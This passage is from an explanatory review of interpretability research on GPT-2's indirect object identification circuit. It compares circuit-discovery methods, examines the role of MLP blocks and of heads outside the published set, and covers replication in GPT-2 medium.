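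That higher score would not be good evidence for the six heads either, because selecting an entire layer does not distinguish them from other heads in the same layer. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to converting its list of edges into a fixed number of components, not to the search itself. Conmy and colleagues' original run, in which all nine heads were on the published list, is a better indication of what ACDC can find.

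CD-T's circuit could contain many of the published heads, even though none of its top 15 components is on the reference list. CD-T has the highest ablation score, but the performance scores aren't for those 15 components alone, so they are weaker evidence against the published heads than they appear. At the same sparsity setting, the library kept 371 of 528 components (70%) in a larger model. The same share of GPT-2 small would be about 110 of its 156 heads and MLP blocks.

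CD-T's top 15 also includes all 12 of GPT-2 small's MLP blocks. Keeping them all may explain CD-T's high score under zero ablation, since deleting MLP blocks can do severe damage. The result is compatible with the published account, in which the heads perform the task with every MLP block intact. To show that the published heads are unnecessary, the researchers would have to remove them from CD-T's circuit and find that it still works.

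Circuits this large would overlap considerably even if their components were chosen at random. When Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three different samples of prompts, the circuits overlapped by 80.3% on average, compared with about 54% expected for random circuits that each kept 70% of the components. The search is fairly stable, but less so than the 80.3% overlap alone suggests.

### The missing MLP blocks

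There is stronger evidence that the first MLP block is necessary than there is for most of the 26 heads, but the 2022 study listed only heads. Knocking out the block reverses the sign of the logit difference, while removing any single head does not do so in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' test.

Searches that treat MLP blocks as components often include the first block. All three EAP methods in the CircuitKIT comparison placed it in their top 15, and CD-T included all 12 blocks, but ACDC's top 15 contained none. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit also runs through the first block. Removing those three edges from the other circuits they had found reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between the two names.

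Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task, so its effect on IOI does not show that it is specific to IOI. It may mainly prepare a representation of each word that later components can use. Wang and colleagues' copying test fits this explanation, because they gave the name movers a name's representation after the first MLP block instead of its original embedding. The block should be in a list of everything the model needs for IOI, but perhaps not in a list of components that choose between the names.

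In Chen and colleagues' test, cutting only the direct edge from the input to the first block barely changed the full model's accuracy. The block still received the output of the first layer's heads. Knocking out the whole block also removes what it does with that output, so the edge and node results need not conflict.

Removing the other 11 MLP blocks does much damage only when they are removed together, so the evidence for them mostly concerns the group. Variengien's causal scrubbing tests also suggest that MLP blocks carry information between the published heads, because the circuit did less than half as well when most of its interactions had to run directly between heads. The two versions of the test differed in other details, so MLP blocks may not account for the whole gap.

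Path patching makes the contribution of MLP blocks easy to overlook because it counts a route from a head through an MLP block to the model's output as a direct effect of the head. A head can therefore enter the list partly because of what an MLP block does with the head's output, while the block itself is left off.

### Heads outside the 26

Three studies have identified six additional heads, each of which appears in only one of the three. Conmy and colleagues found heads 9.2 and 11.11 at a low ACDC threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found that 11.6 responds to changes in the name movers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues added 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 to reproduce the model's mistakes.

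This pattern gives no reason to add a particular head to a common core, but it doesn't show that the 26 are complete, because the studies looked for different things. Heads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 are the strongest candidates, because adding groups of heads that included them made the circuit reproduce more of the model's mistakes under two kinds of ablation. Those mistakes are rare, so a test of average performance could easily miss these heads.

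The EAP searches in CircuitKIT also selected four or five heads outside their reference list. These may be among the 11 of the 26 published heads that the list omits. The two negative heads are obvious candidates, because they have large effects on the logit difference and a search that ignores sign could rank them highly.

In Zhang and Nanda's 12 restoration experiments, no head outside the published circuit passed the cut-off on IOI. The list therefore seems to cover heads with large individual effects well. The heads still missing from it are more likely to have small effects, to matter only on certain prompts, or to become important only after other heads are removed.

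### The same roles in GPT-2 medium

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the path-patching analysis on GPT-2 medium with 1,000 IOI prompts. They found the same main steps, carried out by the same kinds of heads, which suggests that the division into roles is not peculiar to GPT-2 small. The result can't confirm that 9.9 or 8.6 belongs on the list for GPT-2 small, because the heads in GPT-2 medium have separate weights and their numbers don't correspond to those in the smaller model.

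GPT-2 medium has one active negative mover, head 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the subject (S2) and lowers that name's score. Unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small, it therefore helps the model give the right answer. In path patching, it was the most important head for the logit difference. The closest match in GPT-2 small may be backup head 9.7, if that head lowers the score of the name at S2.

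Merullo and colleagues also studied Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one of them. They took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching for this task and IOI. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both. The circuits differed mainly in that Colored Objects used three heads that gather information about the question, in place of IOI's three inhibition heads and its negative mover. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the Colored Objects circuit behave more like the IOI circuit, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is good evidence that inhibition and copying are real mechanisms in the model that aren't specific to one set of prompts.

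The replication used the same method as the original study, so it does not show that another method would divide the heads the same way. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a small set of heads with direct effects on the output, but some of these heads did not attend to either name.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that name movers and copy suppression heads appear after similar amounts of training across a wider range of models, with up to 12 billion parameters. The overall algorithm often stays the same while individual components change, so a role can be more stable than the list of heads that perform it.
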